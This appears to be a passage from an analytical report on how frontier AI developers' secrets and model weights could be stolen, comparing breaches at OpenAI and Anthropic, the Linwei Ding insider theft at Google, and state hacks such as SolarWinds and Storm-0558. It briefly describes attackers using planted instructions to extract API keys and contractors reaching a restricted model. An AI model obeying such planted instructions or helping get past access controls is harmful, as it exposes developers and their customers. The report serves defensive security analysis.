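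Some of these details could help the next attacker, and a developer might reasonably keep the exact control secret. But an attacker would probably gain little from learning whether OpenAI had noticed the emails before the tip, or what it did to check its employees' personal accounts.

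## What do the intrusions that succeeded reveal?

The phishing emails to OpenAI's staff failed at the first layer of defence. At least five other attacks got further, reaching OpenAI's own systems, a supplier's systems or a restricted Anthropic model. No public account of the five describes an intruder reaching model weights. All five involve OpenAI or Anthropic, which may reflect what those companies disclose more than how their security compares with that of Google, Meta or xAI. The count excludes thefts by employees and cases where AI agents broke out of test environments, which are separate problems.

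### The OpenAI forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times made this public in July 2024, in an article that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The account comes from two anonymous people who knew about the incident, and who said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed the incident and said the board knew of it, but the article does not quote her on what the hacker took.

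Executives told the staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not report it to the FBI or any other police, because they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to another country's government. The public found out about fifteen months after the staff meeting, and would presumably have found out later if the two people had not talked to a reporter.

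OpenAI's reasons for believing that the hacker was acting alone aren't public. The belief may well have been right, but a company usually knows much less than an intelligence agency about who a hacker works for or sells to. By not calling the FBI, OpenAI gave up one way of checking.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking but fired him for political reasons. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure and disputed his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the intrusion before he joined. His memo is therefore an informed opinion about OpenAI's defences from someone who wasn't there for the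 incident, and both he and the company had an interest in how its security was portrayed.

The hacker stole methods, or at least conversations about them, but not weights. How serious the loss was depends on what the engineers had written. The published account also leaves out how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted and who noticed it. The hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models, and we can't tell whether they tried.

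### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a few contractors gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had made available only on a restricted basis. They worked for data-labelling vendors, outside firms whose staff write and rate training material for models. Anthropic described the incident in its risk report of 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, then used models outside their assigned work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, places the flaw in a data-collection platform and adds that the contractors gained access through the vendor environment, not the service that Anthropic's customers use.

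Anthropic says it contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It also says that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. Ninety minutes is a good response time, but Anthropic learned of the access only when an outsider tipped it off. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable through it for about two of them. That delay matters more than the response time for judging whether a developer would catch a spy.

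The press had reported a very similar story in April. According to Fortune (2026), which retold Bloomberg's account, an online group that included an Anthropic contractor worked out where the model was, with help from information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group guessed the model's web address on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

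The two accounts probably describe the same incident, since the month, the model and the route through a contractor all match. However, one describes a guessed address and the other a flaw that yielded a key. The part about Mercor is based only on press reports.

The contractors could use Mythos Preview but could not copy it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considered distillation the most worrying possible use of the access. On rud.is's reading, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that measurably improve another model. Collecting that many over two weeks would take about one request every two minutes, which a simple program could send. The access would have allowed this, though nothing published suggests that the contractors did it, and Anthropic reviewed the logs.

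The criminal GTG-50020 had tried many ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. The contractors needed to exploit only one flaw to succeed because they already had accounts on the right platform. They fall between outsiders and insiders, and their success suggests that a legitimate login helped more than hacking skill.

Many other people had such logins. Anthropic's risk report disclosed that roughly 50,000 people used its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 while the filters that block help with biological weapons were switched off. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and the company wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. This was a failure of misuse safeguards, and as far as is known, no one used it to get at model weights. But a state trying to place its own people near a developer's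 models would have found a large and lightly checked workforce.

### Poisoned packages at OpenAI

Most software includes open-source packages, which computers download automatically from public libraries. An attacker who takes over a popular package can therefore run code at thousands of companies without targeting any of them individually. OpenAI disclosed two such supply-chain attacks within five weeks in 2026.

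The package in the earlier attack was Axios, a library that programs use to send requests over the web. On 31 March, hackers took over its maintainer's account and published two infected versions, which installed a backdoor, a hidden means of access, on Windows, macOS and Linux computers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group.

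OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how an automated process for signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran an infected version of Axios, a developer tool. The process had access to a signing certificate, which Apple's devices use to check that an application comes from OpenAI. A thief with that certificate could have made fake OpenAI applications that devices accepted as real, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), by the news site Axios. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to copy the certificate, largely because of the order in which the steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway, hired an outside forensics firm and published its account ten days after the attack.

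OpenAI blamed a configuration error. The signing process fetched a component by a label that can be moved to a new version, instead of specifying an exact version, and it set no minimum age for new packages. SecurityWeek reports that the infected versions were available for only a few hours, so a minimum age of one day would have kept them out. A company with strong defences elsewhere had missed this simple precaution in a process that handled an important secret.

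If Google's attribution is right, code from a group linked to North Korea ran inside the process OpenAI uses to build its software, which is far more serious than the blocked phishing of 2024. But the group had poisoned a package used across the industry, and nothing public indicates that it was targeting OpenAI or that anyone operated the backdoor there. The case suggests that a state-linked group could get into a frontier developer's systems, but gives almost no evidence that North Korea wanted a model.

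In the next attack, malware spread through TanStack, another open-source library, and infected two OpenAI employees' devices. It accessed some of the internal source-code repositories that those employees could use and copied what OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) calls "limited credential material". OpenAI says the malware took no other code or information, and that nobody appears to have used the credentials afterwards. The company does not name an attacker.

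The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products, so the company had to replace certificates for the second time in about six weeks. After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the TanStack package, but the two devices did not have them yet. Six weeks is not obviously slow for changing settings across a large company, but the delay left a known weakness open on some employees' machines long enough for a second attack to succeed.

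### The breach at Mixpanel

Attackers got the least from the breach of Mixpanel, a company whose software OpenAI used to track activity on its website for developer customers. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that hackers got into Mixpanel with a phishing text message. OpenAI says in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the hackers exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and similar details, but no passwords, API keys or conversations. OpenAI's own systems were not involved.

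Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 8 or 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. For more than two weeks, OpenAI depended on its supplier's investigation to learn what the attackers had taken. OpenAI announced the breach on 26 November and stopped using Mixpanel. In December it corrected its notice to say that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users. The stolen details could help someone write convincing phishing emails to OpenAI's customers.

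### The cases compared

| Case | Way in | What the intruder reached | Who raised the alarm | Time before discovery | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, early 2023 | Unknown | Employees' discussions of AI designs | Unknown | Unknown | Press, about 15 months after staff |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Phishing of a supplier | Customers' names, email addresses and similar details | Mixpanel | Unknown | OpenAI, about 17 days after Mixpanel noticed |
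| Axios library, March 2026 | Infected open-source package | A process with access to a signing certificate | Not stated for OpenAI | Package available for a few hours | OpenAI, 10 days after the attack |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Flaw in a platform used by vendors | Use of a restricted model and others | An outside tip | Several weeks | Probably the press in April; Anthropic in August |
| TanStack library, spring 2026 | Infected open-source package | Two employees' devices and some code repositories | Apparently OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI, on 13 May |

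Attackers got in through a third party in four of the five cases, and how they got in is unknown for the fifth. That proportion probably overstates how common this route is, because break-ins that affect only the developer are easier to conceal and so are likely to be underrepresented. The Mixpanel, Axios and TanStack incidents affected other companies too, so news of them was bound to spread, and OpenAI needed to warn customers or have them update their applications. Neither reason applied to the forum intrusion, and OpenAI did not publicise it.

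Even so, suppliers are a practical way into companies that may be well defended themselves. Anthropic reports that several attackers used planted instructions to extract API keys from companies that build services on AI models, and that some groups look for restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A developer has to share its models with these partners so they can do their work, but it can't directly control how well each one guards its access.

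Detection is harder to summarise because the developers publish little about it. Only the Mythos Preview case has a published estimate of how long the intruders had access, and an outsider ended that access. An outside team had also raised the alarm about the SweetSpecter phishing. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI seems to have caught the TanStack malware itself. That malware was part of a widely publicised attack and behaved as publicly described, which should have made it easier to recognise.

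### Did anyone test the barrier around the weights?

At least in these five cases, the intruders probably did not try to go further than the systems they first reached. Mixpanel held only customer details. The contractors' API key gave them access only to Mythos Preview's answers. The Axios malware ran in a process that signs desktop applications, and OpenAI reported no sign that it had spread. The forum hacker may have tried to go further, but no one has publicly reported it.

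The TanStack malware came closest to threatening the weights. It ran on OpenAI employees' devices and took credentials, and a more ambitious attack might begin the same way. But it collected the credentials automatically and, according to OpenAI, did nothing further with them. We don't know whether the credentials, before OpenAI replaced them, could have given access to anything near the weights.

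rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic says protect its weights. They include a limit on how fast data can leave the network, a requirement that two people approve access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs may run. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview would not have encountered any of the ten controls just by using a key, so their case doesn't show whether the controls work.

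### Weak attackers got in

On the pessimistic reading, the cases are alarming because the attackers had so few resources. OpenAI believed the forum hacker was a private individual. The Mythos Preview group consisted of a few contractors. The two infected packages were not aimed at OpenAI, as far as anyone has reported. None of this required the resources of an OC4 operation, although one of the groups may have had state backing. If these attackers could get in, a state that targeted a developer very probably could too.

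That seems right about getting in, but a state that wants the weights must also get them out. Suppose someone gives a determined state a 70 per cent chance of gaining a foothold in a developer's network and, once inside, a 20 per cent chance of getting the weights out (both figures are invented). The chance of theft is then 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 per cent. If that person raises the first figure to 95 per cent because of the five cases, the chance of theft rises only to 19 per cent. The cases are strong evidence about whether a state can get in, but most of the uncertainty is about whether it can then get the weights out.

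The second figure should probably rise a little too. The same management sets the budget for outer and inner defences, and a company that leaves signing certificates where malware on an employee's device can reach them may have been careless with other secrets. But a developer could also have sensibly accepted more risk on office laptops to concentrate on protecting the servers that hold its models, in which case a laptop break-in would be poor evidence about the security of those servers.

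### Separation held

The same facts can also be read optimistically. Intruders reached a forum, a supplier's database, a signing process and some code repositories, and each time the damage seems to have stopped there. Layered security is supposed to work this way. Its designers assume that outer layers will sometimes fail, and they try to keep any one failure from exposing the most valuable assets.

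How much this should reassure us depends on how often intruders actually tried the inner layers. Suppose a strong barrier stops 95 per cent of attempts on the weights and a weak one stops 50 per cent. If all five intruders had made a serious attempt and failed, the likelihood ratio in favour of a strong barrier would be (0.95/0.5)^5, or about 25, which would be very good evidence. If each had only a 5 per cent chance of making such an attempt, the ratio would be (0.9975/0.975)^5, or about 1.12. The second calculation looks much closer to the truth, given what the five attackers seem to have wanted.

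The claim that separation held also comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI hired forensics firms after both package attacks, which makes its account more credible, but it did not name the firms or include their findings in its posts. The only sources for that claim about the forum intrusion are two anonymous people. There is no particular reason to think any of these statements is false, but "no evidence" of further access depends on what the logs recorded, and records can be missing. In Anthropic's trouble with its feedback platforms, the setting that switched off the biological filters had also switched off the record of what they would have caught.

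The pessimistic reading has better support than the other, because the break-ins happened and the barrier has held mostly for lack of attempts. A more informative case would be an attack like the TanStack one, but carried out by a patient human instead of automated malware. That intruder could have kept quiet on the two devices, learned which colleagues had access to the model servers, and used the stolen credentials sparingly. OpenAI's response to well-known malware gives little indication of how long such an intruder would have kept access.

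## What do the insider cases reveal?

An employee already has the login that an outside intruder must steal, and often knows which files are worth taking. In the best-documented theft by an employee of a frontier developer, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent nearly a year copying the company's confidential documents about its AI supercomputers. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions, so prosecutors proved the theft but not a link to the Chinese government.

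### How Ding took the documents

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The jury later convicted Ding of stealing all seven categories of trade secret listed in the indictment, but the verdict doesn't confirm every date and detail in it.

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs, chips widely used to train and run AI models) work efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it, and the models that run on it. When prosecutors first charged him, Google described him as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

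From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded documents to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied text from Google's internal files into Apple's Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the Justice Department's claim that this method evaded Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors data leaving the network. Perhaps the system looked for files it could recognise as Google's and didn't recognise new PDFs made from notes.

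Prosecutors' count of the files grew over time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500, and the 2025 version more than 1,000. By a June 2026 hearing, the government's total was 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors treated only 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

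Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined fundraising meetings for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. Prosecutors say he did not tell Google about either company. That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and a company document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

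### December 2023

On 2 December 2023, while in China again, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, and Google apparently did not look for them.

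Ding then downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have made this copy after signing the statement. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

Google learned of the Beijing pitch on about 29 December. It suspended Ding's network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, where it found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed that someone else had scanned his badge at the office on three days when he was in China. Bloomberg Government identifies that person as one of Ding's former interns. FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

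Discovery came 587 days (about nineteen months) after the first upload and 241 days after the main series of uploads ended.

### Google's controls, one by one

| Control | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access limited by job | Ding's own job covered the documents | Did not stop him |
| Monitoring of uploads | No known response from May 2022 to May 2023; Google noticed the upload of 2 December 2023 by 8 December | Failed for nearly a year, then worked within six days |
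| Logs of network activity | Google searched them on about 29 December 2023 and found the uploads | Worked as a record but not as an alarm |
| Questioning and a signed statement | Ding gave an innocent explanation and hid the earlier uploads | Failed on 8 December |
| Badge records | A colleague scanned his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December | Misleading until Google checked the cameras |
| Limits on network access from China | Ding uploaded files from there on 2 December | Did not stop that upload |
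| Ban on conflicting outside work | Ding disclosed neither company | Failed until five weeks after the Beijing pitch |
| Suspension and laptop lock | Google acted on about the day it learned of the pitch | Worked, but after he had copied the files to his own computer |

If Google's upload monitoring could not recognise a PDF made from notes, it would have missed the thousandth for the same reason as the first, so the 1,255 uploads are closer to one failed test than to 1,255 independent ones. Treating them as independent would wrongly make the monitoring look very bad, because each upload's chance of setting off an alarm that someone acted on must then have been below about 1 in 1,800 for him to have had even odds of escaping notice. The failure was still serious, since nothing else at Google made up for it.

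Google also had an automatic alert for employees whose badge and login placed them in different locations. A badge scan in California combined with a login from China should trigger it, so the badge trick could have exposed Ding. Prosecutors describe no such alert in December 2023. Ding may not have logged in on those days, he may have hidden his location, or someone may have overlooked an alert.

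Google's rules on travel and outside work depended heavily on employees' honesty. Google told its staff to report remote work from abroad, and their contracts forbade jobs that competed with its business. Ding spent nearly five months in China during the main series of uploads, and it is not public whether Google knew where he was. An employer can fire someone for breaking a ban on second jobs, but the ban alone won't reveal the second job.

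The most damaging mistake was probably Google's decision on 8 December to accept the word of an employee it knew had sent confidential files to a personal account. Google already held the logs that would expose the rest, but it did not search them until three weeks later. In between, he made another copy and arranged to leave the country.

Google deserves some credit because its logs went back far enough to reconstruct the theft, and it acted quickly once it understood what had happened. Ding had no chance to take his devices to Beijing. But the files had been in a personal cloud account for up to nineteen months, including during two stays in China, and he could presumably have opened them there. His lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them. The theft convictions did not require proof that anyone else received the files.

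### What remains of the verdict

The jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The verdict was guilty on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage, after about three hours of deliberation. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a policy brief from an American think tank, said he had stolen the technology on behalf of the Chinese government. Coverage from that week is misleading about the case.

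Even the original verdict didn't mean that China had directed the theft. A person commits economic espionage by stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding had argued before the trial that the charge could not apply because no government had sponsored him. The judge, Vince Chhabria, replied that the law doesn't require government sponsorship, as Courthouse News reported in 2025.

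On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts, largely because of the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had built those counts on the uploads of 2022 and 2023, but their best evidence about the Chinese government came from the last months of 2023, when Ding applied to a state-backed talent programme and Zhisuan planned to sell to state bodies. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. By late 2023, in the judge's words, Ding had developed only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government".

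The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had wanted nearly six years (Atkins 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

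Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The State Department announced those sanctions on 19 October against Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets. MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors, however, had alleged that Ding signed over a 7 per cent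 stake in return for investment. The department's statement is a government's judgement rather than a court's finding, and it doesn't supply the evidence that Chhabria found missing.

### Chip documents are not weights

Ding stole design documents for Google's AI computing systems. Some covered its tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips Google designs for AI work, and the machines and software built around them. Others covered the equivalent systems for GPUs and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. The first indictment also listed the design of the software that assigns work to the chips. These documents would help someone who had the chips and engineers to build an AI supercomputer, but none of the seven categories of stolen documents includes a trained model.

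The notes method would not work for stealing weights, because it only copies text that a person can select and paste, and the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Ding's 14,000 pages came to about 1.4 gigabytes if each PDF page took up 100 kilobytes, which is a guess. A single terabyte is roughly 700 times as much. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its model servers would have a good chance of stopping a transfer of that size, but Ding's average of about 40 pages a day would not stand out among ordinary uploads.

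Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff who needed them for their work. These statements may both be accurate, because the trade secrets were a small part of what he took. The lawyers also argued that Google's precautions were too weak for the documents to count as trade secrets, and the jury evidently disagreed. But the law requires only reasonable secrecy measures, which are far less than a developer would need against a state.

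His authorised access included confidential information about AI models. That could mean anything from a description of how a model uses the chips to the model itself. Nothing in the charges suggests that he could copy weights or tried to.

Still, some of what went wrong at Google has little to do with file size. Its investigators trusted an employee who had already broken the rules. Ding also found a helper for his badge fraud, which matters for one of the controls Anthropic describes, that two people must approve access to its weights. Such a rule forces a thief to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. It protects much less if staff are used to doing small favours for each other without asking why. (The intern may well have believed there was an innocent reason.)

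### Other cases, proven and unproven

Google had lost secrets to an employee before. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in its self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files from an internal server. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, and prosecutors dropped the other 32 charges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge sentenced him to 18 months and called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. The case is another example of an employee with a legitimate login taking many files, though it involved no state and no language model.

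Two newer cases should carry less weight because they began as allegations, as did the charge against an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer for allegedly taking its secrets. In early 2026 federal prosecutors charged several Silicon Valley engineers over secrets about Google's chips. A civil complaint is one company's version of events, often written while it is competing for the same staff, and no prosecutor has to approve it. A criminal charge has to meet a higher standard, but even a conviction can be overturned, and a judge threw out seven of Ding's 14.

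Employees of technology companies sometimes work for a foreign government. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted private information about Twitter's users, and his appeals later reached the U.S. Supreme Court (*Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix*, 2026). Twitter was not an AI developer, and looking up user data is much easier than copying weights. But Abouammo, unlike Ding, was convicted of acting on a government's behalf from inside a large technology company.

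### What a prosecution tells us about the employer

A conviction for theft shows that the employer's controls failed to prevent the theft and that someone eventually discovered it. The discovery counts in the employer's favor, but in Ding's case the failure seems to matter more.

Suppose a company with strong insider monitoring would have a 10 per cent chance of letting a theft like his run for a year, and a company with weak monitoring a 60 per cent chance. That gives a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of weak monitoring. Suppose also that, after such a failure, the strong company would have an 80 per cent chance of catching the thief before he left the country, and the weak one a 40 per cent chance. That gives a ratio of 2 in favour of strong monitoring. The combined ratio is 3 in favour of weak monitoring, so someone who began with even odds should now think weak monitoring 75 per cent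 likely. All four percentages are invented, and the result applies only to how Google protected design documents in 2022 and 2023. Google may have changed its controls since, and may have guarded its model weights much better even then.

Comparing developers by counting their cases would be a mistake. Google appears in three of the cases above, perhaps because more people steal from it, or perhaps because it has far more employees, keeps better logs and is more willing to call the FBI. A developer with no prosecutions might have loyal staff, but it might also be unable to tell when someone copies its documents, or might prefer to dismiss people quietly. Outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate from the number of prosecutions without knowing how many thefts took place, since three public cases could be three of six thefts or three of sixty.

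The way Google caught Ding also suggests that there are more undetected thefts. A second round of uploads and a public pitch to investors exposed him, but neither was necessary for the theft, which he had completed by May 2023. If he had left Google quietly that summer and never pitched in public, Google might never have searched his logs. It seems reasonable to think that some employees, at Google or elsewhere, have stolen files and left quietly, though this case doesn't show how many.

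### Insiders who work for an intelligence service

The judge in Ding's case described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing, the same judge spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Both descriptions can be true, since a thief can be persistent but careless. Ding fits OC3 in RAND's tiers.

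An insider directed by an intelligence service would have different aims from Ding, who wanted to start a company and so had to advertise what he knew. A directed insider has no product to sell and good reason to stay in the job, because continued access may be worth more than any single set of files. Such a person would probably take less, choose it more carefully, and stop when continuing seemed risky. The service could advise the insider on what the employer monitors and spread the work among several people who do not know about each other. It could also recruit someone who already has the right access, or spend years helping a promising candidate get hired.

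This skews the public record of insiders heavily towards people who steal for themselves. If ten employees stole for themselves, each with a 40 per cent chance of ending up in a public court case, and ten stole for a state, each with a 2 per cent chance, we would expect four public cases of the first kind and 0.2 of the second. There would be about an 82 per cent chance that no state-directed case became public, and a reader of the record would probably conclude that insiders are nearly always opportunists, although half of them were working for a state. These figures are invented too, and the true number of state-directed insiders at AI developers could be zero, but a list of people like Ding is only weak evidence that there are none.

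Directed insiders may be less of a threat than this suggests. Recruiting an employee is risky for an intelligence service, because the employee may refuse and report the approach. A recruited employee also has to communicate with a handler and usually expects payment, and both leave traces that a lone thief doesn't. If very few people had access to the weights, they would also be easier to vet and watch than the thousands who can open a design document.

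A state can also benefit from theft without directing it. China's talent programmes offer money and facilities to people who bring expertise home, and Ding applied to one on his own initiative. For a government that wants chip designs or training methods, a steady supply of volunteers may be cheaper than running agents, and the government can truthfully deny having ordered any theft. Volunteers are a less plausible source of model weights, since few employees can copy them and a private start-up would struggle to explain where its model came from.

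Developers can protect themselves against the volunteers to some extent, mostly by acting on the logs they already keep. They are less able to catch a trained agent who stays within the limits of the job, because the signs of such an agent (a meeting abroad, an unexplained payment, a defector's list of names) mostly don't appear on the company's network. Catching that kind of insider may depend more on a government's counterintelligence service than on anything the developer installs.

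## How have states broken into leading technology firms?

States have also broken into technology companies without recruiting anyone who works there. Since 2009, at least eight cases have become public in enough detail to compare, and the victims include Google, Microsoft and several companies that sell security products. Seven of the eight are attributed to China, Russia or an unnamed state, and the other to the United States and Britain. These attributions come from companies, investigators and leaked documents, not from trials, and most of the accused governments deny involvement.

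### Google and RSA

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that hackers had stolen intellectual property from its corporate network. Four weeks later, Google disclosed the theft in *A new approach to China* (2010), saying that the attack came from China and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

The attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. According to The Washington Times (2010), someone had probably found the flaw more than a year earlier, and the attacks on 20 to 30 high-tech firms had begun in the summer of 2009. Google has not published the date of its break-in, so the intruders may have had access for a few days or for about half a year.

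RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that displayed constantly changing login codes. According to RSA, attackers emailed a spreadsheet called "2011 Recruitment plan" to two small groups of its employees in March 2011. The mail filter sent the message to the junk folder, but one employee retrieved it and opened the attachment, which exploited a previously unknown flaw in Adobe's Flash software. The phishing emails sent to OpenAI's staff might also have succeeded if the company's filter had moved them to junk folders instead of blocking them.

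The intruders stole secret keys used to generate the login codes, which tens of millions of people relied on. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, later found a copy of the email dated 3 March, and RSA announced the theft two weeks after that date, on 17 March. RSA blamed a nation state without naming it. RSA later confirmed that hackers had used the stolen information in an attack on the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

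### SolarWinds, FireEye and Microsoft

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. Hackers had broken into SolarWinds by September 2019. They added a backdoor to Orion, and from March 2020 SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to customers in official updates. About 18,000 customers installed an infected update, but the hackers went on to target only a small fraction of them. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's SVR, and Russia denied it.

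The security company FireEye, itself an Orion customer, uncovered the campaign. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for an employee's login checks, and the employee said the phone wasn't his. On 8 December 2020, FireEye announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. Five days later, the company exposed the Orion backdoor. SolarWinds had missed the intruders for about fifteen months, and its government customers had missed them for up to about nine.

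Microsoft then found that the same attackers had been reading its source code since late November. According to its final account, they downloaded small parts of the code for three products, including its Azure cloud service and its Exchange email software, and searched the code for passwords and keys. Microsoft said they had not reached customer data or the systems that run its services. Its internal defenses therefore seem to have limited the break-in, though the evidence for this comes from Microsoft's own investigation.

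### What the stolen Microsoft key allowed

The theft of a Microsoft signing key, discovered in 2023, is the best documented of the eight cases. The main source is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

When someone signs in to an online mailbox, the provider's identity system checks who they are and issues an access token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox without asking for a password again. Anyone who steals the key can therefore forge passes in other people's names.

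A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys. Several sources told the Board that the group has ties to the Chinese government. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, and two further mistakes made it far more powerful than it should have been.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the procedure caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still valid.

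The key also should not have worked for company and government accounts. However, Microsoft had built a shared service that listed the valid keys for both consumers and organisations, and it had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, therefore accepted passes signed with the consumer key.

With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. It chose 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft thinks the group limited its targets to reduce the risk of discovery. The victims included US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State visited Beijing. The key could have opened other Microsoft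 applications too, but Microsoft says its logs show that the group used it only for email.

### Who noticed

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw something odd in its mail systems, and the next day a detection rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The department's rules recorded which applications normally opened its mailboxes and flagged anything unusual. "Big Yellow Taxi" had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated.

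The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought one, and few organisations analysed the log in detail. Victims without the licence could not look back at what had happened, because Microsoft had not kept that data for them. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had bought the licence and had spent three years learning to spot unusual access to its mailboxes.

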